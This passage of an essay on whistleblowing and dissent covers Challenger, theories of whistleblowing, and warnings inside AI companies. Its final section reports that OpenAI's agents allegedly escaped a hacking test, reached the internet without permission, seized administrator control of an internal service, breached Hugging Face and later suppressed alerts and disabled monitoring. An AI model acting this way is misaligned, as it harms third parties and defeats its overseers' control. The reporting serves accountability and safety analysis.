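An anonymous report helps protect its author, but the recipient cannot ask the author questions or judge their expertise, and in a small team people may guess who wrote it anyway. Many hotlines are also better suited to reports of misconduct than of danger. IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* warns that anonymity may limit an investigation, and asks for named individuals and the specific rules that they broke. An engineer whose warning was overruled to meet a launch date may have no rule-breaker to name.

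Submitting the warning through a surrogate works better where the organisation allows it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. An employee can also stay anonymous while checking the warning and sign it later. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company staff, runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders question independent experts without revealing their identity or any confidential information (AIWI, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). The Engineering Council also tells engineers to test their judgement against expert opinion before blowing the whistle.

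### Records, confidential files and lawyers

Goodearl's notebook of her dealings at Hughes was crucial in the court case that followed, but the case also raised the question of whether she had reconstructed parts of it later. Each entry should therefore be written on the day. It should record the date, who was present, what each person said about the danger, what they decided and who agreed to do what. If an entry turns out to be wrong, adding a dated correction is better than changing it.

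*Options for Action When an Engineering Ethics Threshold Is Reached*, a chapter in an engineering ethics textbook, advises keeping copies of supporting documents.

People get into legal trouble over the notes they keep and the information they disclose. Under the NSPE code, notes that refer exclusively to an employer's work belong to the employer, and engineers may not disclose confidential technical information without consent unless the law or the code allows it.

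Copying files to a personal account gives the employer a separate reason to dismiss the person, and sometimes a legitimate one. OceanGate's lawsuit against Lochridge and the Marine Corps's action over Gayl's computer use both shifted the argument from the danger to the conduct of the person who had reported it. It is safer to note a document's title, date and location, so that a regulator or court can ask for it by name. After an important conversation, the employee can send the manager a short email that begins "As I understood it, you have decided to…". Both sides then have the same dated record on the company's system.

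US law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official in order to report a suspected violation. Wilson and colleagues stress that the exemption does not cover the press or the public. Telling a journalist can therefore expose someone to a lawsuit even if the warning is correct.

An employee should see a lawyer before copying anything, contacting anyone outside the company or signing a severance agreement. A sudden poor review or an invitation to an unexplained meeting with human resources is also a good reason to see one. The lawyer should be the employee's own, since the company's lawyers act for the company. AIWI recommends getting independent legal advice before escalating a high-stakes concern, even internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal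 whistleblower laws. But most people report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no more dangerous than external reporting.

The Engineering Council disagrees, saying that reporting a concern internally "will usually be the safest and most effective route". Its advice is mainly for the UK, where the law protects internal reports broadly, while AIWI's is largely for American employees, whose legal protection is less consistent. For an ordinary disagreement about a test, a lawyer is unnecessary and may make the conversation worse.

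### What the method costs

Somebody who accurately warns of an unlikely incident will usually look wrong. Suppose the engineer in the example writes ten memos about ten different releases, each with a true 3 per cent chance of an incident, and is overruled every time. The chance that all ten releases go smoothly is about 74 per cent, and if they do, most managers will have concluded that the engineer raises false alarms. Stating the probability in each memo gives the engineer some protection, because a smooth release does not refute an estimate of 3 per cent.

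Too many warnings also make each one less informative. If a specialist objects to nine in ten of the releases that would lead to an accident and three in ten of the safe ones, a warning should triple the odds a manager assigns to an accident. If the specialist objects to six in ten of the safe ones, the odds should rise by only half, which is less than the factor of 1.6 that the director with the 0.5 per cent estimate needed before agreeing to a delay. AHRQ similarly advises keeping the two-challenge rule for cases where somebody may be at high risk of harm. Withdrawing a warning in writing when new evidence undermines it probably restores some credibility, though the experiments did not test this.

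False alarms also cost the company money. If the engineer won all ten arguments but had overestimated the risk tenfold, the company would spend $200 million to avoid $40 million of expected losses.

Colleagues who know that someone writes down every conversation will say less in front of that person, who may not notice the change. They may also stop mentioning the half-formed doubts that a safety team most needs to hear. Some memos are written mainly to protect the writer in a future inquiry. They describe the danger at length and go to a long list of people but ask nobody to do anything, so they do not reduce the risk. Colleagues can usually tell, and they may be suspicious of the next honest memo too.

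The method also takes months of work and may achieve nothing. An article hosted by the Online Ethics Center advises would-be whistleblowers that it may be best to wait and gather more information, and to consider the consequences for their families and colleagues. Unger's hotline sometimes told callers that they seemed to have been badly treated but would find it very hard to prove, and would probably do better to drop the matter and look for another job.

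## The ethics of dissent inside an organisation

Unger's hotline sometimes advised employees to drop a hopeless complaint and find another job. That may be good for the employee, but it does not settle whether silence is right while other people remain in danger. Since about 1980, philosophers have mostly debated when an employee may go public and when an employee must. Often, though, the employee should simply accept the decision, and then neither question arises.

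### The case for accepting the decision

People who take a job agree, within limits, to let somebody else set the priorities, and large projects could not run otherwise. If a hundred engineers could each veto a release, and each mistakenly vetoed one sound release in a hundred, together they would block about 63 per cent of sound releases, assuming their mistakes were independent. Organisations therefore consult engineers but leave the decision to somebody else.

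The specialist also lacks some of the relevant information. Rahul Sagar, a political theorist who studies state secrecy, argues that officials who leak seldom know what constraints the decision makers faced or all the possible consequences of a disclosure. He adds that leakers override people whom voters put in charge. Kumar and Santoro reply in *A Justification of Whistleblowing* that everybody chooses with partial information, so a rule against acting on it would forbid every disclosure, including one that exposed a crime. Sagar's point about voters is also much stronger in a government than in a company, because executives such as Stockton Rush are not elected.

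Jerald Mason, who led the Thiokol managers on the night before Challenger's launch, defended the decision by saying "We listened to their reasons more than their intensity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role*. This principle is hard to fault, since managers who gave way to whoever was most upset would teach their staff to shout. But the engineers were required to prove that launching was unsafe, rather than the managers having to prove it was safe, and no reasons the engineers gave could have met that standard.

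### When overruling a warning becomes a wrong

Whether a warning proves correct is a poor guide to whether a manager was wrong to dismiss it. A manager can overrule a correct warning without wronging anybody, for instance after weighing it fairly against a bigger danger, and can do wrong by ignoring one that later proves false. Who bears the danger and whether the manager has been honest about it matter more.

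NSPE's ethics board considered a dispute in which nobody was in danger, though the public may have lost some money. An engineer at a defence contractor objected that a subcontractor's plans were unsatisfactory and wasted public money, and managers rejected the advice. The board decided that the engineer had a right to pursue the matter as a question of conscience but no duty to do so.

When a decision endangers people who have no part in it, the manager is risking something that belongs to them. The Challenger crew did not know about the O-ring problem, so they could not have agreed to the risk. It is worse if the manager also hides the disagreement from whoever is entitled to settle it, or describes it falsely. Thiokol's managers called their reversal an "engineering assessment". If they had written that their engineers advised against launching and that four managers had overruled them,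 the recommendation would have been just as bad, but a reader at NASA would have known what to ask.

### De George's conditions and Davis's objections

Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, set out the best-known conditions for going public in the early 1980s, while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. An engineer may go public about an unsafe product if:

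1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the engineer has told their superiors about it;
3. the superiors have not dealt with it, and the engineer has tried every channel inside the company, up to the board of directors.

The engineer must go public if two further things are true:

4. the engineer has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company is wrong;
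5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

De George offered his criteria for whistleblowing as a rule of thumb. He set a high bar for a duty to blow the whistle because whistleblowers often suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* connects this to a general rule that nobody has to make huge sacrifices for other people's interests, even important ones. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether the personal risks put whistleblowing beyond the call of duty altogether.

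De George's test of evidence needs some adjustment for a deprioritised warning. An engineer who puts the chance of an accident at 3 per cent cannot show that the accident will happen, but could convince an impartial observer that the estimate is fair and that the company is imposing that risk on its customers to save ten days.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1996) argued that De George's approach had deeper problems, describing "a flood of exceptions" that seemed to swamp the rule. If the duty to blow the whistle is a duty to rescue strangers, it should lapse when the rescue would seriously harm the rescuer, as whistleblowing usually does. Many famous whistleblowers exposed lying or waste, which may not physically harm anyone. And whistleblowers so seldom prevent the harm that almost nobody could have strong evidence beforehand that they would succeed.

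Davis instead based the duty on complicity. Roughly, employees must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work, belong to the organisation voluntarily, and believe that it is doing something seriously wrong to which their own work will contribute unless they speak. Their beliefs must also be justified and true. The employee is like someone who discovers they have driven a getaway car, rather than a passer-by at an accident. The duty can therefore hold even when speaking requires a large sacrifice, because people generally have to sacrifice more to stop doing wrong than to help a stranger.

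De George and Davis disagree about whether an engineer may go public over an honest mistake. De George's test is harm, so an engineer may go public even if the company's leaders sincerely think the product is safe. Davis's test is wrongdoing, and a leader who openly weighs a danger against a deadline and misjudges it slightly may not have done anything wrong. Many deprioritised warnings involve honest mistakes like these.

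De George's defenders say that Davis misread the theory. De George wrote about dangerous products, so a case of waste or lying is no exception to his rule, and he did allow for the harm to the whistleblower. The objection about success is harder to answer, because an employee who has a duty to act only if they expect to succeed can nearly always find a reason to stay silent.

Davis's account covers only people still inside the organisation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. On his account, Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson after leaving it, would not be a whistleblower. An employee could also apparently escape the duty to blow the whistle by resigning.

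### Boisjoly as a test case

Boisjoly's managers overruled him on the night of 27 January 1986, and he spoke to outsiders only after the disaster, so there are two decisions to judge, one before the launch and one after it. That night he had about twelve hours in which he could have telephoned a journalist or somebody senior at NASA.

By De George's conditions, Boisjoly was not permitted to go public. The harm was serious and he had told his superiors, but he had not gone to Thiokol's board, which could not have met in time. The requirement to exhaust internal channels assumes that there is time to use them. Sissela Bok, another early writer on the subject, also treated whistleblowing as a last resort but made an exception when there was no time for the regular channels, which would have allowed Boisjoly to go public. He still had no duty to do so, because his evidence was too thin to convince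 an impartial observer that the joint would fail. Publicity might have worked, though, since the launch director later said that he would have stopped the countdown.

Davis's theory is harder on Boisjoly. He had worked on the seal for years, and Thiokol was about to present its managers' opinion as an engineering judgement. If that was serious wrongdoing, his work was contributing to it. But he had spent the evening arguing that the launch was dangerous, so it is hard to call him complicit. It would also be harsh to expect him to see, just after losing an argument with four vice presidents, that they were doing wrong rather than making a mistake. Neither theory gives much reason to blame him for going home.

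The positions are reversed on the second occasion, when Boisjoly gave evidence. Seven people had died by then and nothing he said could save them, so a duty to prevent that harm could not explain why he should speak. Davis tested his theory on this testimony because the main facts were well known and largely undisputed. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalls having about two hours alone to organise his notes before the first closed hearing, on 14 February, while the company's publications department prepared professional slides for management's version. If he had kept quiet, his years of work would have contributed to an account that misled the Commission about why the crew died.

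De George's defenders can fairly answer that honest testimony would make later flights safer, and that answering an official inquiry is not going public in De George's sense. But most people who admire Boisjoly's testimony do so because they think he owed the Commission the truth, not because of its effect on later shuttle flights, and Davis explains that obligation better.

### Loyalty

De George and Davis both hold that disclosure needs a justification. The usual reason given is that employees owe their employer loyalty. Norman Bowie argued that more important duties can outweigh this duty of loyalty, but that the disclosure is still disloyal. Ronald Duska denied that the duty exists, because a company buys labour for money and neither side owes the other devotion. Robert Larmer thought that whistleblowing was compatible with loyalty, and Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers argued that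 employees owe their loyalty to the organisation's stated aims.

Duska's answer is good where the company's shareholders are concerned but weaker for the whistleblower's coworkers. If Thiokol had lost its NASA contract, people on the production line who had never heard of blow-by would have lost their jobs. *Self trust within trust betrayal* examines whistleblowers in a family business, a combat unit, an internship and an academic programme, each of whom knowingly betrays somebody's trust. They might be right to do it and still owe that person an explanation.

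The idea that dissent can be loyal fits Boisjoly well. In his *Closing Remarks*, he told his audience to expose practices that would lead to an unsafe product, and in the same passage said they had a responsibility to promote the best product for the company. His advice on 27 January would have served Thiokol far better than its managers' advice did. But some companies make money only because their product is dangerous, and an employee who exposes such a company does not serve its interests in any ordinary sense. Bowie's view accounts for that case because it allows a disclosure to be both disloyal and right.

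Loyalty to a company's stated aims can help protect a dissenter. If the company has publicly promised to put safety first, employees can hold it to that promise, and a dissenter who quotes it is harder to portray as disloyal. This may not help much. After Thiokol moved Boisjoly and McDonald to other work, the Los Angeles Times' *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers* said that most bureaucracies valued "loyalty over truthfulness", even in matters of the highest national concern.

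### Motive, evidence and the duties of an office

Kumar and Santoro wrote mainly about government secrets, but their conditions for disclosure apply fairly easily to companies. The information must be supported by adequate evidence and should be relevant to the people who receive it, and the discloser must not pass on anything they know to be false. The disclosure must also concern the public interest, by which they mean it must reveal an injustice or rights violation that the people affected do not know about. They add that disclosure becomes a duty when nobody else has the information.

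Their third requirement is the right kind of intent. Since nobody can read minds, they propose a "harm test", under which a disclosure is justified, at first sight, if the risk to the discloser is greater than the discloser's expected advantage. A grudge or a hope of reward does not disqualify anyone as long as the risk is still greater.

A test that requires whistleblowers to risk more than they stand to gain gives odd results with real figures. The people who sued under the False Claims Act lost about $6,500 a year and could expect to receive about $140,000. On money alone, somebody thirty years from retirement would lose $195,000 and pass the test, while a colleague ten years from retirement would lose $65,000 and fail it with the same documents. Better legal protection would also make the test harder to pass, because it would reduce the risk. Kumar and Santoro acknowledge that a disclosure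 made for selfish reasons can still bring criminals to justice. The evidence matters more than the motive, since a fact-checker can check a document without knowing why somebody handed it over. This is also a reason to accept anonymous disclosures, and Kumar and Santoro accept them where the law does not protect the discloser.

Kumar and Santoro agree with their opponents that disclosure is unjustified where an organisation has an established procedure for dealing with employees' concerns. This rule is difficult to apply to deprioritised warnings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered Michael Peck's earthquake objection at every stage and rejected it each time. Kumar and Santoro allow an exception when a procedure is so limited that it prevents redress, so the question becomes whether the rejection was fair. A fair procedure probably needs, at a minimum, an appeal to somebody who did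 not make the original decision.

The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola shift attention from the individual to the organisation. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) distinguishes theories that treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience and a last resort from theories that treat it as an ordinary duty to answer for how an organisation uses its power. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* they argue that whistleblowing as individual dissent can be praiseworthy without being a duty, but that it becomes a duty as part of an organisation's practice of public accountability. On their view, people who hold an office in an organisation owe one another an account of how they use that office, and reporting a wrong is an ordinary part of the job.

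On this account, speaking up takes much less heroism, which is an advantage because few people are heroic. But the account is most useful before leaders have decided. An engineer who has reported a danger through the proper practice and received an answer has done what the office requires. If the leaders go ahead regardless, the ordinary duty gives little guidance about what to do next. Ceva and Bocchiola suggest using the two kinds of theory together. For a deprioritised warning, reporting and escalating inside the organisation would then be a routine duty, and going outside would be a matter of conscience.

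### Guerrilla government

Some officials resist a decision without objecting to it openly. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, called this "guerrilla government" in *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006). Her guerrillas are career officials who are unhappy with what their agency is doing but choose, usually for tactical reasons, not to go public with all or part of their disagreement. They leak documents, write letters for pressure groups to sign, carry out orders slowly, or let a superior make a mistake they could have prevented. In one of her cases, wildlife officials in Nevada worked with environmental groups behind their superiors' backs to get water for drying wetlands.

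O'Leary stresses that guerrillas, officials who quietly obstruct policies they oppose, come from every political direction and include destructive people as well as constructive ones. Many readers will sympathise with those who defend wetlands. But if an official may quietly obstruct a policy because it harms birds, that official has no good reason to object when a colleague obstructs a policy that protects birds.

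Secretly obstructing a decision is harder to justify than dissenting openly. An engineer who lodges a formal dissent can lose the argument and learn from it. If the same engineer pretends to have mislaid a test form so that the launch slips a week, they take over the decision without taking responsibility for it, and nobody can point out that the test was unnecessary or that the delay has pushed a safety repair into the following month. The managers will also draw wrong conclusions from the delay, perhaps that the test team needs replacing.

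Unlike covert obstruction such as foot-dragging, anonymous disclosure puts forward a claim that others can check and the public can debate. Sagar wants leakers of state secrets to identify themselves so that the public can judge their motives, but even an unsigned memo can be checked against the files. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets "political vigilantism", yet thinks it can be justified if it stays within suitable limits and reveals something the public ought to know and debate.

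Covert resistance is sometimes right. In 1940 Chiune Sugihara, Japan's vice-consul in Lithuania, issued more than 2,000 transit visas, mostly to Jewish refugees, against his ministry's instructions. He faced a grave and obvious wrong, and the refugees had so little time that an open campaign within the ministry would have saved nobody. A dispute over whether a launch carries a 1 per cent or a half per cent chance of an accident is very different, and honest people can disagree about it.

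### Staying, refusing and resigning

Someone who has openly argued against a decision and lost can stay and support it, stay but refuse a particular task, leave quietly, or leave and say why. In Hirschman's terms, these options mix exit and voice, but the moral question is partly about the danger and partly about the person's own part in it.

Staying is often the best choice for the people at risk. A safety specialist who stays can watch for the first signs of trouble, and the next person in the job may be less careful. But people can use this argument to excuse almost anything, so it helps to decide beforehand what would make staying pointless, such as a second refusal to run the same test. Someone who sets the limit afterwards will tend to set it just beyond whatever has happened.

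Refusing a task makes sense when the objection is to lending one's name to it. Allan McDonald would normally have signed Thiokol's launch recommendation as its senior representative at Kennedy. He refused, and Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. The refusal did not stop the launch, but it kept McDonald from endorsing something he thought dangerous, and it meant somebody else had to take responsibility by name. Refusal makes less sense when the task itself reduces the danger. An engineer who refuses to monitor a launch because they object to it puts the people on board at greater risk.

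Quiet resignation does the least for the people at risk. The employee stops contributing, but the product may still contain their design, and the company can replace them without answering any questions. Leaving quietly is a way of withdrawing from the problem, though it is reasonable when the employee is exhausted or has a family to protect.

Someone who resigns publicly gives up their job for a single chance to be heard, as several AI safety researchers have done since 2024. Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, opposed the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980. He told President Carter beforehand that he would resign whatever the outcome, and he kept silent until the mission was over. The mission failed and eight servicemen died, but because Vance had already given notice, nobody could accuse him of objecting only because it had failed. Few dissenters can time their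 objections so precisely, and few are famous enough for their departure to make the news. Someone who resigns publicly also has a duty to the colleagues who stay to describe them fairly, since many may share the worry and be trying to address it from inside.

### Many hands

Sometimes so many people each contribute a little that nobody seems responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Each of the four Thiokol managers who recommended the launch could say that his opinion made no difference because the other three agreed. Thiokol could say that NASA took the final decision, and senior NASA officials could say that nobody had told them. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who approved the launch had not clearly understood a warning from Rockwell, another contractor, about ice on the launch pad. It also found, correctly, that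 the decision-making process was flawed, but that finding does not hold any individual responsible.

If the excuse that one's own vote changed nothing worked for one of the four managers, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible for recommending the launch. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that act alone makes no difference. On that view, each manager shares the blame for what they did together. Dividing that blame into quarters would be wrong, because each manager's guilt would then halve if four more people had joined the vote.

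Shares of blame need not be equal, however. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that people at different levels of a hierarchy have different power to resist an unjust practice, and so different degrees of responsibility. Mason could have stopped the recommendation alone, whereas a technician who had once measured an O-ring could not. In a paper about Roger Boisjoly's case, reprinted in *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020), Russell Boisjoly, Ellen Curtis and Eugene Mellican tried to recover the idea of individual responsibility within large organisations, which they thought diluted it.

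Silence also becomes more likely as more people know about a danger. Suppose each of them would be glad if somebody reported it, but the personal harm from reporting it is a quarter as large as the benefit each would get from a report. In the standard game theory model, each person is tempted to leave it to the others. If two people know, the chance that nobody speaks is about 6 per cent. If ten know, it is about 21 per cent, because each of them keeps quiet 86 per cent of the time. Kumar and Santoro's duty to disclose when nobody else has the information is clearest when only one person knows, so it is weaker in a larger group, where silence is more likely. A group can avoid this quite easily if its members agree who will speak.

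Dissent is harder when colleagues are themselves implicated in the problem. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) is a mathematical model of Britain's National Health Service in which colleagues choose whether to support a whistleblower over a problem that outsiders could not easily verify. Once colleagues are implicated beyond a certain level, none of them supports the whistleblower. This level is lower when managers have more influence over colleagues' careers. Protecting the whistleblower from dismissal does not change it, because the colleagues fear for themselves, and raising the hospital's legal liability does little if the problem is unlikely to come to light. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of hospitals. Still, they suggest that it is both kind and practical for a dissenter to say plainly that colleagues acted in good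 faith, because this gives them less to lose by agreeing.

### What a dissenter owes when the danger is uncertain

The discussion so far has mostly concerned dissenters who were right. A wrong warning can also hurt people, and they did not agree to that risk either. York (2020), writing about philosophers who publish dangerous ideas, proposes weighing one's confidence in an idea against the consequences of publishing it, both if it is right and if it is wrong. The same rule suits decisions about whether to escalate a safety warning.

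Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer thinks there is a chance *p* that a fault will bring down an airliner and kill 150 people. Telling a newspaper has a one in five chance of getting the fleet grounded in time. If the engineer is wrong, the story will frighten some travellers into driving instead, and two more people will die on the roads. Going public saves lives on average if 0.2 × 150 × *p* is greater than 2 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 6 per cent. If a confidential report to the regulator is as likely to succeed but does a twentieth of the harm when the engineer is wrong, the threshold drops to about a third of 1 per cent. In general, a person needs much less evidence to escalate a warning quietly than to publish it. De George's demand for documents that would convince an impartial observer is reasonable before going to a newspaper but excessive before going to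 a regulator.

Even a true warning can do harm if people misread it. In 1995 British regulators warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Microsoft's product managers had a similar worry when they told Andrew Harris that a public warning would alert hackers. Their worry had some basis, although it also served their interests.

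*Inspiring Others to Ethical Action*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, tells engineers to ask whether they are confident that they know what is right and whether they can improve the situation. Most dissenters will find it easier to narrow their claim than to become more confident. Boisjoly could not honestly have said that Challenger would explode, but he could have said that no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53 °F and that nobody had shown the seals would work below that temperature. Both statements would have been true even if the shuttle had returned safely.

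A dissenter who turns out to be wrong should say so to the same people who heard the warning, and just as prominently. For example, a note to their manager is not enough to correct a warning they gave to a newspaper.

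## Internal warnings at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

No official inquiry has yet published findings on a warning inside an AI company, so nobody has compelled both sides to testify and hand over documents the way the Rogers Commission did. Outsiders must rely on four kinds of record. A company admission is a fact the company has stated itself, and it is most reliable when it embarrasses the company. Reporters have also seen some documents, such as emails, but usually publish only a few lines of them. An allegation rests on the word of a named or anonymous source. A court claim is what one side in a lawsuit says it can prove but has not yet proved.

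### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran alignment research, led it. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, that safety had come second to products, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is an allegation, but he made it under his own name and was in a good position to know. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never supplied the 20 per cent and had turned down requests for much less. Sam Altman, the chief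 executive, replied to Leike that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but did not confirm the claim about computing power.

The promise was easy to defer. A fifth of a fixed stock of computing time over four years could mean 5 per cent of that stock each year or almost nothing until the last year. On the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 and still maintained that it was keeping its word. The amount also would not grow with the company, so if OpenAI's capacity doubled, the promised computing time would fall to a tenth of the total. OpenAI's leaders had publicly acknowledged the danger when they made the promise, so Leike's complaint was about how much priority they gave it.

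Few other people criticised OpenAI under their own names at the time, and money may be one reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, declined to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), his refusal put at risk about $2 million in shares, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Kokotajlo later helped organise the 2024 open letter on a right to warn.

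### The 22 cases collected by AIWI

The largest collection of such cases is the 22 that AIWI had published by March 2026. AIWI had found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and focused on those about AI safety or the leading AI developers. Of the 22, six involve named people and sixteen involve anonymous sources.

Only two of the six named cases began after 2022. One is Kokotajlo's, which AIWI groups with the open letter. The other is that of Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee who reported internally, and then to regulators and the public, that the company's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product, and AIWI lists Jones as still working there.

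AIWI found that all six named cases had some impact on the company. But it counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and anyone well known enough for a case study has already attracted scrutiny, so the figure could hardly have been lower. Disaster inquiries have the opposite bias, because they examine cases where warnings did not prevent the disaster.

The sixteen anonymous cases are among 30 that AIWI tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. They are a mixed group, listed in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. One concerns slow progress on a data centre project and another concerns Altman's ownership of an investment fund, but neither is a warning of danger in the sense used here. In a third, about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the insiders included senior Pentagon officials.

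The clearest warnings came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X told the Washington Post that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that AI tools could produce sexual abuse images of children. They also gave the newspaper internal documents, which lend the allegation some support. For most of 2025, xAI's safety organisation had two or three people. French police raided the company's offices days after the story appeared in February 2026.

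In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. Testers said they had found some dangerous capabilities in an earlier model only two months into testing. AIWI records that METR, a non-profit AI evaluator that had tested OpenAI's models, corroborated the account. AIWI's summary does not mention whether anyone objected to managers or how managers responded, so the case shows how OpenAI weighed testing against speed but not how it treated a warning.

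A leaked Meta policy document permitted chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. The legal department, engineers and the company's chief ethicist had all approved the policy, so the people responsible for objecting had apparently agreed to it.

AIWI did not ask any of the companies for their side, though it invited the whistleblowers to review their own case studies. It attributes six of the anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. By either count, these two companies account for most of the anonymous cases. They may be worse than their competitors, or they may have more unhappy former staff and more reporters following them. The collection would not include a company whose employees never talk to journalists or one whose managers fixed every problem.

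### The emails about monitoring

The best-documented case of an AI company deprioritising a warning is at OpenAI, where two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring and the executives answered by pointing to the release schedule. New York Times reporters saw messages setting out the employees' concerns. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI then brought in no additional security measures.

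DT Next, which carried the story, reports that two employees said their colleagues had been raising concerns about testing for months. Messages seen by the reporters also included questions about vulnerabilities in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. According to the employees, the company brushed each question aside or acted too slowly. They said Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. The story does not name the executives who answered the emails, so the public still does not know who accepted the risk, or whether anybody formally did.

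An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" in changing its security practices. The published reply does not dispute the emails. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which its story disclosed.)

Outside researchers described a similar response. Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into the company's systems. In messages the reporters saw, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

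Reuters reported in November that warnings about a different danger, the theft of OpenAI's technology, dated back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* carries the report, which relies on five unnamed people. They said employees had taken concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it was one of the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in security.

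Two news organisations described the same pattern, which is stronger evidence than one report, but some of their anonymous sources could be the same people. One Reuters source also said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure. If that is right, the leaders found people for the work about three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, and a month after an incident that embarrassed them worldwide.

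### What OpenAI noticed before the July breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Its account of the preceding weeks is a company admission, and these are the decisions it describes:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
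|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and, on 6 July, told the software's maker about the flaw |
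| 7 July | Leaders of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another | Hacking tests resumed |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert led investigators to evidence that OpenAI's agents might be behind the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The breach took place between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the team's observation and two weeks after the on-call decision. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

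If the New York Times's account is accurate, the executives who answered the emails put a release date ahead of a danger they understood. Nobody had to make that choice in the May, June and July failures. Nothing in the May entry shows that the team's observation reached anyone with the power to stop the tests. The on-call staff in June apparently judged the activity tolerable, and the leaders in July did not see what the messages meant.

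OpenAI has an interest in that distinction, because a missed signal damages its leaders less than one they overruled. The report is the company's own account and is mostly technical, and OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind. The dates are credible because they embarrass the company, but the explanations for the decisions need independent support.

OpenAI's remark that some early signals look clearer "with the benefit of hindsight" is fair to the on-call staff. Many alerts come to nothing, and without knowing how many came in during a normal week, nobody outside can tell whether letting the test run on 27 June was careless. The remark is less persuasive about early July, because finding that something has taken administrator control of an internal service is not routine. The responders quickly closed the hole and informed the software's maker, as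 they would after an ordinary break-in. But the intruders were probably the company's own models, and two days later OpenAI was testing models of that kind again.

OpenAI accepts part of this. It says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that several specialist teams may need to work together to recognise it. Someone who saw only a security flaw had no reason to ask whether the next test should go ahead.

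The report also gives some support to the two employees. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly on its internal coding tools and less on research. An alert might not have been enough, because the test had continued after an earlier one on 27 June.

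Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI also plans to write down which signs require escalation, who may halt a test and who must approve restarting it. The plan covers problems detected by employees as well as by software.

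Parts of this were still plans in August, and they depend on the monitors working. In October OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

### The July letter

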